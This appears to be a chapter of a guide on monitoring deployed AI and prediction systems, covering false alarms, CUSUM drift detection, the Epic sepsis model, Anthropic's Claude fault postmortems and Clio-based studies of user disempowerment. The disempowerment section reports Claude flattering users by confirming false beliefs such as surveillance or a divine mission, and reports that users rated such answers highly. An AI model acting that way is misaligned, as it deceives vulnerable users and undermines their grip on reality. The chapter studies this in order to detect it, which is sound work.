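Trying to solve these problems by measuring everything produces false alarms. If the service affects none of twenty independent metrics and the council tests each at the 5% level, the council has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, as calculated earlier. If it repeats the tests every month, it should expect about twelve a year. Staff who investigate them and find nothing will soon stop looking. Measuring everything also lets an operator who wants good news search the twenty metrics for one that improved by chance.

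The simplest remedy is to name the primary outcomes in advance. If the council says before launch that it will judge the service on arrears and eviction cases, it has two main tests instead of twenty.

The council can also *correct for the number of tests*. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of metrics, which gives 0.25% for each of twenty and brings the chance of any false alarm back to about 5%. It works even if the metrics are related, as arrears and evictions are, but the council will miss more real harms. A test for worsening that would detect a particular harm 80% of the time at the 5% threshold would detect it only about 37% of the time at 0.25%, assuming normally distributed errors. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of alarms that are false, and is often a better choice for deciding what to investigate.

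A third remedy is to *confirm the result on new data*. The council treats any metric that fails the 5% test as a suspicion, then tests it again on tenants from the following month. A metric that the service doesn't affect has a 0.25% chance of failing both times, so the chance of a false alarm among the twenty metrics is again about 5%. If each test detects a real harm 80% of the time, both will detect it 64% of the time. This is better than 37%, but it takes twice as much data and another month, during which any harm continues.

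These remedies don't justify ignoring a serious case. If a tenant loses her home because the service told her to skip a court hearing, the council should investigate that day, regardless of the average outcomes.

### Who decides which outcomes count?

A result can be a success for the operator but a failure for the people affected. Suppose the tenants' service saves the council £600,000 a year and keeps 800 people out of arrears, but also causes 40 others to lose their homes. Evaluators may be able to estimate each of these numbers, but no statistical method can establish how many people kept out of arrears make up for one lost home, or how much the savings should count.

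An overall score still depends on a judgement about how much each part matters. For example, Kim and colleagues gave every subcategory equal weight in their framework for outside assessors, which is a practical choice but still a judgement.

Letting *operators* choose makes sense because they know what the system can do, hold most of the data and have to act on the results. But they are likely to choose what matters to them. Practitioners told Leest and colleagues about outcomes such as customer satisfaction, conversion rates and prevented losses. These are sensible measures for a bank, but they might all leave out a person who is wrongly refused a loan.

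*The people affected* have to live with the results, and they know about harms that would not occur to an operator. But they may disagree with one another. A tenant who received the last of the hardship fund and one who applied a day later may have opposite views of the same service. Evaluators also don't always make the effort to consult them. Kim and colleagues list affected communities among the groups that assessors should interview, but their two trials included nobody from those communities. In one trial, of a tool for allocating housing assistance, they interviewed seven people involved in running or using the tool, but nobody in the role of someone who needed the housing.

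*Public bodies* can weigh one group's interests against another's and require an unwilling company to hand over data. This is part of the appeal of Ho, Martin and Tagal's proposal to give continuing evaluation a basis in law. However, public bodies can be slow and remote, and sometimes they operate the system themselves. The council, for example, would be judging its own service. Kim and colleagues favour outside assessors to reduce such conflicts of interest, but an assessor's independence doesn't settle which outcomes should count. Kim and colleagues drew their own criteria from existing research and their experience of building AI systems.

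The choice probably shouldn't belong to any one of these groups. A public body can require every operator to include a few outcomes, such as evictions. People affected by the system should be able to add others, and the operator can add its own. The results should be published separately for each outcome and each group, so that savings can't offset lost homes in a single score. If the council still wants to keep the service, its elected members should have to explain publicly why the benefits justify the harm.

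## How is worsening performance detected in a running system?

Suppose housing advisers check a random sample of answers from the tenants' service each week and find that 5.0% are wrong on average. One week, 5.5% are wrong. The council needs to know whether anything has really changed and, if so, what, because the remedy depends on the cause.

### Three reasons an error rate can rise

*The inputs may have changed*, which engineers call data drift. Suppose the service gets 4% of rent questions wrong and 9% of questions about benefit appeals. If appeals make up 20% of all questions and rent the rest, the overall error rate is 5.0%. If appeals rise to 30%, it becomes 5.5%, although the service is no worse at either kind. The council would see the mix of questions shift while the error rate for each kind stayed flat.

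*The right answers may have changed*, as when the service keeps quoting last year's benefit thresholds. Engineers call this "concept drift." The questions and answers look the same as before, but errors start on the day the rules change and affect only the questions those rules cover.

*The system itself may have changed* because of a new model version, an edited prompt or a faulty server. It then answers the same questions differently, often starting at the time of a software release and sometimes only for some users.

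An alert can have several possible causes. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) describes a website that suddenly records fewer visits from younger users. An advertising campaign may have brought in older shoppers for a while, so the company can wait. A competitor's sale may have changed how younger users behave, so the company should retrain its model. Or someone may have changed the data format, and an engineer needs to fix it. The company can't tell which of these happened from the visit figures alone, so it also needs a dated record of campaigns, market events and software changes.

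Such records often exist, but nobody connects them to the monitoring. In Leest and colleagues' focus groups with practitioners, faulty data was the most common kind of failure. One team found after a few months that a filter had been removing a quarter of its data. Another recorded every configuration change but did not automatically compare those changes with sudden shifts in the model's predictions.

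Drift can also be slow for years and then sudden. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (2025), which examines a model used across the US veterans' health system, reports relatively minor drift between 2016 and 2019 and treats the start of the pandemic as a separate period of sudden drift. An annual audit might have been enough in the earlier years, but it could have missed months of drift in 2020.

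### Telling a small rise from noise

Suppose the weekly error rate is normally 5%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, about what chance alone produces when advisers check 1,900 answers a week. A single week at 5.5% is then weak evidence of a change, since about one normal week in six is at least that bad. But if the true rate has risen to 5.5%, a service that gives 40,000 answers a month will give 200 more wrong ones every month.

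A *control chart* plots a measurement over time, with a limit beyond which somebody should investigate. The best-known version raises an alarm when a result is more than three standard deviations from the average, which here means a week above 6.5%. False alarms are rare, but each alarm depends on a single week's result, so the chart is slow to reveal a small, lasting rise.

A *cumulative sum* chart, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence from successive weeks:

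*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *m* − *k*)

Here *x*ₜ is this week's error rate and *m* is the normal rate, 5.0%. The allowance *k* is usually half the rise the council wants to catch, which here is 0.25 points. The total *S* starts at zero and can't go below it. Each week it rises by however much the error rate is above 5.25%, or falls by however much it is below. A common choice is to raise the alarm when *S* passes five standard deviations, which here is 2.5 points.

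In this invented run, the true error rate rises to 5.5% at the start of week 3.

| Week | Error rate | Change before the floor at zero | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | −0.55 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.3% | +0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 5.4% | +0.15 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 5.9% | +0.65 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 5.1% | −0.15 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 5.6% | +0.35 | 1.05 |
| 7 | 6.1% | +0.85 | 1.90 |
| 8 | 5.0% | −0.25 | 1.65 |
| 9 | 5.7% | +0.45 | 2.10 |
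| 10 | 5.3% | +0.05 | 2.15 |
| 11 | 5.8% | +0.55 | 2.70 |

The alarm comes in week 11, the ninth week of the higher rate. No week comes close to 6.5%, so the three-sigma chart would raise no alarm.

Statisticians compare charts by their *average run length*, the average number of weeks before an alarm. The standard values for these two charts, counting only alarms for a rise, are as follows.

| True error rate | Three-sigma chart | CUSUM |
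|---|---|---|
| 5.0% (no change) | 741 weeks | about 930 weeks |
| 5.25% | 161 weeks | 38 weeks |
| 5.5% | 44 weeks | 10.4 weeks |
| 6.0% | 6.3 weeks | 4.0 weeks |
| 6.5% | 2.0 weeks | 2.6 weeks |

The CUSUM detects a rise to 5.5% in about ten weeks, compared with 44 for the three-sigma chart, and gives fewer false alarms. The three-sigma chart detects a large jump slightly faster, so it makes sense to use both.

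These averages assume that the weekly errors are normally distributed, that one week's error doesn't affect the next, and that the council knows the normal rate. If the council thinks the normal rate is 5.0% when it is really 5.2%, the CUSUM will give a false alarm about every 60 weeks instead of every 930.

### Why repeated checks need stricter limits

The council might instead run an ordinary significance test at the 5% level each week to check whether the average error rate since launch differs from 5.0%. The chance of at least one false alarm would then be about 14% after five tests, 19% after ten and 25% after twenty. This chance grows more slowly than it would if the tests were independent, because each test reuses the earlier data, but a council that keeps testing for long enough is certain to get a false alarm.

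*Sequential tests* correct for this. If the council decides in advance to look five times at equal intervals, it can use a significance threshold of about 1.6% each time and keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%.

If the council wants to check as often as it likes, it can keep a running score that starts at 1. Each week it multiplies the score by how many times more likely that week's result would be at an error rate of 5.5% than at 5.0%. If the error rate is still 5.0%, the expected value of the score stays at 1, so the chance of the score ever reaching 20 is at most one in twenty. The council can therefore check every week and raise the alarm if the score reaches 20, though it will usually need more data than a single test on a well-chosen date would.

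With the numbers above, the CUSUM *S* is half the natural logarithm of this score, except that *S* can't fall below zero. An alarm at 2.5 points therefore corresponds to a score of about 148.

The floor at zero matters when a problem begins late. Without it, a year of normal weeks would push the score so low that, after a rise to 5.5%, it would take about another year to return to its starting point. With the floor, the council loses the guarantee that the chance of a false alarm stays within 5%, and it will eventually get a false alarm. The running score is therefore better for testing a new model version from its release date, and the CUSUM is better for monitoring with no end date. Both methods also work for counts of complaints.

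### When the right answers come late or never

Checking 1,900 answers a week, at five minutes each, would take more than four full-time advisers. Rao and colleagues list drift detection among the field's unsolved problems, and the lack of ground truth is a large part of the difficulty. The council has four options that take less staff time, but each depends on an assumption that may be false.

The operator can pay experts to review a smaller sample of answers. This assumes that the sample is random and that the experts can recognise a right answer from the transcript. The main problem is noise. With 100 answers a week, the standard deviation of the measured error rate rises to about 2.2 percentage points, and even a CUSUM designed for that sample would take roughly 90 weeks on average to detect a rise from 5.0% to 5.5%. A small review is more useful for finding large problems, or for checking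 one kind of question just after its rules have changed.

The operator of a service that answers tenants' questions about benefits can send it *fixed test prompts* every night and compare the answers with an answer key. Because the questions stay the same, a lasting change in the results suggests that the system has changed. The test is reliable only if the prompts resemble what tenants ask, go through the same servers and software as tenants' questions, and are checked against an up-to-date key. If the benefit rules change and nobody updates the key, outdated answers will still be marked correct.

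The council can use *a model grader*, another language model that marks every answer. This assumes that the grader's error rates are known and stay the same. Suppose the grader flags 80% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. If the share of wrong answers rises from 5% to 5.5%, the share of all answers it flags rises from 8.75% to about 9.13%. But the flagged share would rise by about the same amount if the service stayed the same and the grader began flagging 5.4% of right answers. The council should therefore keep the same version of the grader and ask experts to re-mark some of its decisions, including answers that it passed.

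Finally, the council can *estimate the error rate without new correct answers to check against*. If it knows that the service gets 4% of rent questions and 9% of appeal questions wrong, it can calculate the overall rate from this month's mix of questions. Other methods use the model's confidence. If a model is 90% confident in each of 1,000 answers, and that confidence is accurate, about 100 of the answers are wrong. All these methods assume that the relation between questions and right answers hasn't changed, so they can work under data drift but not under concept drift.

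Many teams use an even rougher guide to a model's performance, which is whether its inputs or predictions have shifted. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 works, notes that engineers rely on such shifts when they lack ground truth. This can work for dramatic changes. One team in the focus groups expected its model to give a positive prediction in about 5% of cases, and would treat a jump to 20% as a clear sign of trouble. Smaller shifts caused many false alarms, which another team reduced by acting only when several signals moved together.

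### When acting on a prediction hides the outcome

Outcomes can be missing as well as late, because people who act on a prediction may prevent the outcome that would have shown whether it was right.

Suppose a hospital's model raises alerts for 100 patients, 50 of whom would become seriously ill without extra treatment. Doctors respond to the alerts and prevent 20 of the illnesses. The records then show 30 ill patients among the 100 alerts, so the model seems to have been right 30% of the time when the true figure was 50%. The more illnesses the doctors prevent, the less accurate the model appears, and an engineer who didn't realise this might try to fix a model that was saving lives.

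Treatment prompted by a model's alerts can make the model look much less accurate than it is. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated a model whose accuracy never changed. When its alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the share of alerts that seemed correct was about 65% below the true share, and the share of ill patients the model seemed to catch was about 40% below the true share.

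The most direct remedy is to withhold the model's output for a few randomly chosen cases and observe the outcomes. Some teams in the focus groups did this with "control traffic", one practitioner's term for cases where the model made predictions but nobody acted on them. Two other teams said that regulations or business risks prevented them from withholding action. In a hospital, a patient might die because an alert was withheld, and this objection gets stronger as doctors come to rely on the model.

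Ansari and colleagues propose estimating the missing outcomes instead. In the example, the correction is simple:

true share of correct alerts = observed share + (illnesses prevented ÷ alerts) = 30% + 20/100 = 50%

The hospital can't count the 20 prevented illnesses, but it can estimate them. If doctors treated 40 more patients than they would have without the model, and treating two such patients prevents one illness, the estimate is 20 prevented illnesses. The method recovered the true figures in simulations. A real hospital would need an accurate estimate of how well the treatment works. That estimate depends on an untestable assumption that the hospital has accounted for everything that affects both who gets treated and who becomes ill. The method also assumes that the model influences doctors only through its alerts.

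A hospital could try to avoid the problem by running a CUSUM on the model's calibration, which is how well its predicted risks match outcomes. But Ansari and colleagues cite simulations in which one such method became less effective as doctors trusted the model more. Updating the model is also risky. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* points out that developers build a model on data from patients treated without it, so using it successfully can make its predictions inaccurate. If developers then retrain it on the new records, it may underestimate the risk for patients like those its alerts saved.

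### The Epic sepsis model

Doctors' actions can also make a poor model look good. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model that predicts which hospital patients will develop sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) found an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals.

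At the alert threshold studied, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. Only about 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight of them to find one case. Alerts would have been most useful for patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly. The model identified 183 of these patients, about 7% of all patients with sepsis.

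Much of the gap between the two AUROC figures comes from how Epic and the researchers decided when sepsis began. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The researchers used a definition closer to official ones and excluded scores that first triggered an alert after a clinician had acted. Singh said Epic's definition was not the one that matters to patients, though he did not call its analysis wrong.

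*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested how a sepsis model's measured performance depends on the timing of its predictions. According to a summary by 2 Minute Medicine, the model's AUROC was at best 0.87. It fell to 0.62 when only predictions from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis were counted, and to 0.47 when only those from before the first sign of treatment were counted. In 84.8% of cases, signs of treatment appeared before the patient met the criteria. The model's predictions apparently reflected doctors' suspicions, and its original version used antibiotics as an input. However, the study covered a single medical centre, and a shortage of data early in a patient's stay may explain part of the fall.

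A control chart of Epic's preferred measure would probably not have revealed this. The measure counted predictions that came too late to help, a fault that could exist even if the model had not got worse.

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital system can tune on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original at the same sites. It was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians had shown any sign of recognising sepsis. This is strong evidence that the new version does more than repeat what clinicians already suspect.

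The sepsis model still produces many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. To catch one case that would begin in the next 12 hours, staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts. The results also leave out some patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving, before they had a blood count, because the model can't score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

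The problem of hidden outcomes also affects this study. Patients were counted as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. The new version's alerts may have prompted some of those orders, which would make its predictions look more accurate. The original version ran silently in the background during the study, so it could not have prompted any. The recorded rate of sepsis did not change when the new version was introduced, which suggests that the effect was small. The study did not test whether the model saves lives.

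According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025, but more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

### Three faults in Claude

Worsening caused by a change to the system should be the easiest kind to detect, because the developer makes the change and knows when it happened. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) shows why detection can still take weeks. In it, Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, describes three faults that overlapped in August and September 2025.

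The longest-lasting fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's systems started sending some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for much longer inputs. At first this affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic shared work among its servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

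On 25 August, a configuration error on some servers began to produce odd output, such as Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions. Code released the same day exposed a bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs for the chips to run. The bug sometimes dropped the most probable next word from the model's options. An earlier workaround had hidden the bug, but Anthropic had just removed it because its engineers thought they had fixed the underlying cause.

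Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, about three weeks after the first fault began. It released a fix for the misdirected requests on 4 September, 30 days after they began, but the fix didn't reach every platform until 18 September. The faulty characters appeared for eight days. Anthropic undid the change behind the compiler bug after ten days for one model and 18 days for another.

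Anthropic gives several reasons why its evaluations missed the faults. The results were noisy, and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged answer could still pass. The company did not run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that served its users. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't seem to share a cause, and nobody immediately connected their rise on 29 August with that day's routine change.

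Averaging over all requests makes a fault like this hard to see. Suppose that 0.8% of requests were misdirected, and that those went wrong 25% of the time instead of 5%. The overall error rate would rise only from 5.0% to 5.16%, and the tenants' CUSUM would take well over a year, on average, to detect the change. A few hundred test prompts sent to the affected servers would show the difference in one night. Once a request had gone to a wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too, so some users had one bad conversation after another while others noticed nothing.

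Anthropic said that it would develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the systems that users reach. It also added tests for unexpected characters. But in spring 2026 its evaluations missed problems again, this time in Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes to its products:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. Its own tests had shown only a slight loss of quality, but users disliked the change and it reversed it on 7 April.
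- On 26 March, it tried to save users money by clearing old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning again at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive until 10 April.
- On 16 April, it told the model to write shorter responses. Weeks of testing had found no harm, but a broader set of evaluations later included one with a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

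The servers and the models were working properly, so better tests of the servers would not have been enough. Many of Anthropic's staff were also using a different version of Claude Code from the public one, and when staff did test the public version, an unrelated change to the display hid the bug in most sessions. Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the public version, test every change to the tool's standing instructions more broadly, and release risky changes gradually.

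Both accounts come from the company responsible for the faults, but there is some outside evidence for the later one. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo published an independent audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls, which are the model's requests to read files, edit them or run programs. She found that Claude was increasingly editing code without researching the problem first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in her audit, but the symptoms she described closely match the faults the company later found.

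## What can the records of many conversations show?

Some harms would not change the error rate of the tenants' service. A tenant might start asking the service before every decision about money, even if all its answers are correct. Someone who read her conversations might notice this, but the council can't afford to have people read every conversation. Tenants also write about debts, illnesses and violent partners, and may not want council staff to read any of it.

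Some developers deal with both problems by having a language model read the conversations and showing staff only what large groups of conversations have in common.

### How Clio groups conversations

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic does this for Claude. Their system, Clio, works in four steps.

1. *Summarise.* A model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details. Ordinary software records simple facts such as the number of turns.
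2. *Group.* Clio turns each summary into an *embedding*, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. An algorithm called *k*-means then sorts the summaries into *k* groups, or clusters, by putting each one with the nearest of *k* central points. *k* can be in the thousands.
3. *Describe.* A model reads a sample of the summaries in each group and writes a title and a short description.
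4. *Arrange.* A model sorts the groups into broader categories, which analysts can explore as a map or a tree.

Suppose a tenant gives her name and address and says her landlord wants her out because she lost her job at the bakery. The summary might be "asks how to respond to an eviction notice after losing a job". The analyst would see only a group of several hundred conversations titled something like "Respond to eviction notices".

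Analysts can find problems in conversation records without knowing in advance what to look for. Using Clio, Anthropic once found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but Anthropic investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together to abuse the service, and removed them. Clio is also cheap to run. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

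In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right one of 20 categories, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy fell to 84% on a similar set about harmful subjects, perhaps partly because the model that wrote those conversations was evasive. People also checked 200 summaries of real conversations and found 96% accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some requests.

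### What privacy costs

Clio protects privacy at several points. The first summaries and the group descriptions are meant to omit private details. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts, and another model removes descriptions that still reveal something private. In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the original texts contained information that could identify a person or a small group, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions.

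A language model made those judgements too. It was 98% accurate on a separate test set, but it may overlook the same kinds of detail as the model that wrote the summaries. *Urania* (2025) points out that Clio's privacy guarantee is hard to state exactly because it depends on how well Clio's models behave. The paper proposes a version with *differential privacy*, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect the output. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how an attacker could extract private information from summaries like Clio's.

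These protections also hide information a monitor would want. *CLIOPATRA* gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum group size. With that minimum, if the tenants' service told 30 people in a month to ignore a court summons, the analyst would either not see their conversations or see them only as part of a larger group about court letters. Clio also treats information that identifies a small business as private and doesn't support analysis by location, so the council might not learn that most of the trouble involved one landlord or one estate. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio can't prove that a behaviour is absent and is no use for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

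For safety investigations, Anthropic turns off the minimum group sizes and the final audit, and lets a small number of authorised staff trace the results to individual accounts. The council would have to decide whether anyone should be able to do this with tenants' conversations, and for what reasons.

### Measuring disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio to look for a harm that users may not notice. They consider a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Losing a skill is not enough by itself, so someone who can't navigate by the stars because they have GPS is no less empowered.

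A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They compare it to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient understands about their illness. That control creates the potential for disempowerment even if the doctor behaves perfectly.

The researchers rated three kinds of potential from none to severe.

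| Kind of potential | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI lets a minor factual error pass | The AI supports a questionable belief | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information |
| Value judgement distortion | The user occasionally asks what the AI thinks is right | The user regularly relies on the AI to judge right and wrong | The user systematically hands moral judgement to the AI |
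| Action distortion | The user asks for direction on minor decisions | The user delegates some significant decisions | The user delegates many decisions across different parts of life |

They also rated four *amplifying factors*, which might make disempowerment more likely but are not disempowering in themselves. These were treating the AI as a superior authority, becoming emotionally attached to it, depending on it to get through the day, and being vulnerable, for example because of a mental health crisis.

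The sample contained 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model first removed clearly irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation on all seven scales.

It rated 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300, as having severe potential for reality distortion. Severe ratings for the other two kinds were rarer, but each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability.

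The rate varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, as did about 5% of those on health and wellness and on society and culture. In software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations, the figure was below 1%. A developer that tracked only the overall average could therefore see it rise or fall because the share of programming conversations had changed, even if the rate within each subject stayed the same.

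Disempowerment potential was generally more common where the amplifying factors were more severe. But the same model rated both from the same transcript, so some of this link may come from how it rates. For instance, it might give the AI's answers worse ratings when the user is obviously distressed.

The AI more often distorted reality by flattering users than by inventing facts, which it rarely did. It agreed with what they already believed, including claims that they were under surveillance or had a divine mission. Users typically asked for confirmation, received it and built on it, and the potential for distortion grew over the course of most of these conversations.

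The researchers also looked for signs that harm had already happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. In 0.018%, they had acted against their own values, for example by sending a partner a message written by the AI and then regretting it. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never go back and tell the chatbot. But they had checked these classifiers on only a handful of positive examples, and any false alarms would inflate the figures.

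The study can't follow a person from one conversation to the next, so it can miss effects that build up over months of use. It also covers only one company's consumer product, and other chatbots have different models and users.

### Users' ratings and the preference model

Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion had a higher thumbs-up rate than average. The problem in the tenants' service example also occurs in a real product.

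Conversations in which users seemed to have accepted a false belief had above-average ratings. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on the AI's words and come to regret it. This suggests that a thumbs-down can reveal only harm that users have noticed. The comparison doesn't prove that disempowering answers caused the higher ratings, since nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer.

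If users reward such answers, a developer that trains on their approval could make the problem worse. The researchers therefore tested a *preference model* (another name for a reward model). They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to provoke disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used the best-of-*n* method described earlier to select the ones that the preference model scored highest. As *n* increased, the share of disempowering answers among those selected should have risen if the model scored them higher than other answers, and fallen if it scored them lower.

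The share barely changed in either direction. The preference model was therefore less dangerous than the raw ratings suggest, but training with it probably wouldn't fix the problem either. The evidence is limited because the prompts were not typical of real use, and the model that classified the answers sometimes gave near-identical answers different labels.

### Why most flags for a rare harm can be wrong

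All these rates depend on how well a model classifies conversations. Sharma and colleagues had a person rate 50 conversations on the seven scales, which gave 350 ratings. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the same level as the person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because on a four-level scale a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

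The researchers deliberately included many severe cases. This was a sensible way to check whether the model recognises them, but it gives little evidence of how often the model wrongly flags ordinary conversations. When a harm is rare, these false alarms can matter more than missed cases.

Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is severe. Suppose also that a classifier has 90% *sensitivity*, meaning it flags 90% of severe conversations, and 99% *specificity*, meaning it passes 99% of the others. In a million conversations, it would produce these results.

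| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Not severe | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flags are correct, or about 8%. A developer that used the share of flagged conversations as its estimate would report a rate of 1.09%, about eleven times the true rate. For half of the flags to be correct, the classifier would need a specificity of about 99.91%.

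The disempowerment study reduces this problem by screening out most conversations first, but doesn't remove it. Its figure of 0.076% is about 1,140 conversations. If the larger model wrongly rated 1% of the 110,233 conversations left after screening as severe, those errors would make up about 1,100 of the 1,140. Fifty human ratings of reality distortion are too few to rule out a 1% error rate.

The study produced some false alarms. In one analysis of people who treated the AI as an authority, the second most common pattern was the reverse, with users insisting that the AI call *them* "Master". The study also missed some cases. In a test on 5,000 rated conversations, the first screen discarded about 12% of those that the larger model would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. Sharma and colleagues advise against treating their rates as precise.

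### Correcting the rate with human checks

If a developer knows its classifier's error rates, it can correct the estimate with a formula:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.001, which is the true rate. But when the harm is rare, a small error in the assumed specificity can make the estimate badly wrong. If the specificity were really 98.9% and the developer still assumed 99%, the formula would give about 0.0021, more than twice the true rate. If the specificity were really 99.1%, the estimate would be negative.

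It is safer to have people check random samples of both the flagged and unflagged conversations. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 of the 10,890 flagged conversations and find that 83 are severe. The developer can then estimate that about 900 of all 10,890 flags are correct, with a 95% margin of error of roughly 190.

The missed cases are harder to count. Only about one in 9,900 of the unflagged conversations is severe, so reviewers who read 1,000 of them have a 90% chance of finding none. Finding none in 1,000 is still consistent with a rate of up to about 0.3%, which would mean nearly 3,000 missed cases in a million conversations. The developer would therefore have very little idea of the total number of severe conversations, even though it would know fairly well how many of its flags were right.

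Reviewers can find more of the missed cases by concentrating on conversations that the classifier almost flagged. Suppose 80 of the 100 missed cases are among the 20,000 conversations just below the threshold. If reviewers read a random 2,000 of those conversations, they should find about eight missed cases, and the developer can multiply that number by ten to estimate the total in the group. This sample excludes conversations that the classifier scored as completely harmless, so reviewers should also read some of them.

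Human checks also reduce privacy, because somebody has to read the conversations. Anthropic's appendix to *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025) describes one compromise, in which three people labelled 100 conversations that users had agreed to share, for instance by submitting feedback or reporting a bug. Their labels matched Claude's 84% to 94% of the time, depending on the question. But people who send feedback may write differently from people who don't, so a classifier that works well on their conversations may do worse on everyone else's. If the council instead asked a random sample of tenants for permission to read their conversations, some would refuse, but the council would know how many.

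### Estimates of mental health emergencies

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave estimates for three kinds of distress among ChatGPT's users.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

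For suicide, the share of users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Some people appear in more than one row.

Platformer, a technology newsletter, calculated that 0.07% of 800 million weekly users was 560,000 people showing signs of psychosis or mania. By the same arithmetic, each 0.15% figure meant 1.2 million people. These numbers are large enough to justify concern, but they are no more reliable than the percentages behind them. OpenAI explains that it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases, and compares the problem to testing for a rare disease.

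False alarms can also distort the share of users much more than the share of messages. They are scattered across many people, while a person in a real crisis is likely to send several worrying messages and still count only once. Suppose each user sends 70 messages a week, the classifier wrongly flags one message in 200,000, and OpenAI counts a user after a single flag. If 0.01% of all messages are flagged, false alarms would make up only 5% of those flagged messages. But they would add about 0.035% of users to the count, which is half of the 0.07% in the table.

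These figures cannot show whether ChatGPT or Claude has more users in distress. The disempowerment study, which used newer data, found severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300, while OpenAI counted users and messages. Anthropic's category is also much broader and includes bereavement, abuse and money troubles.

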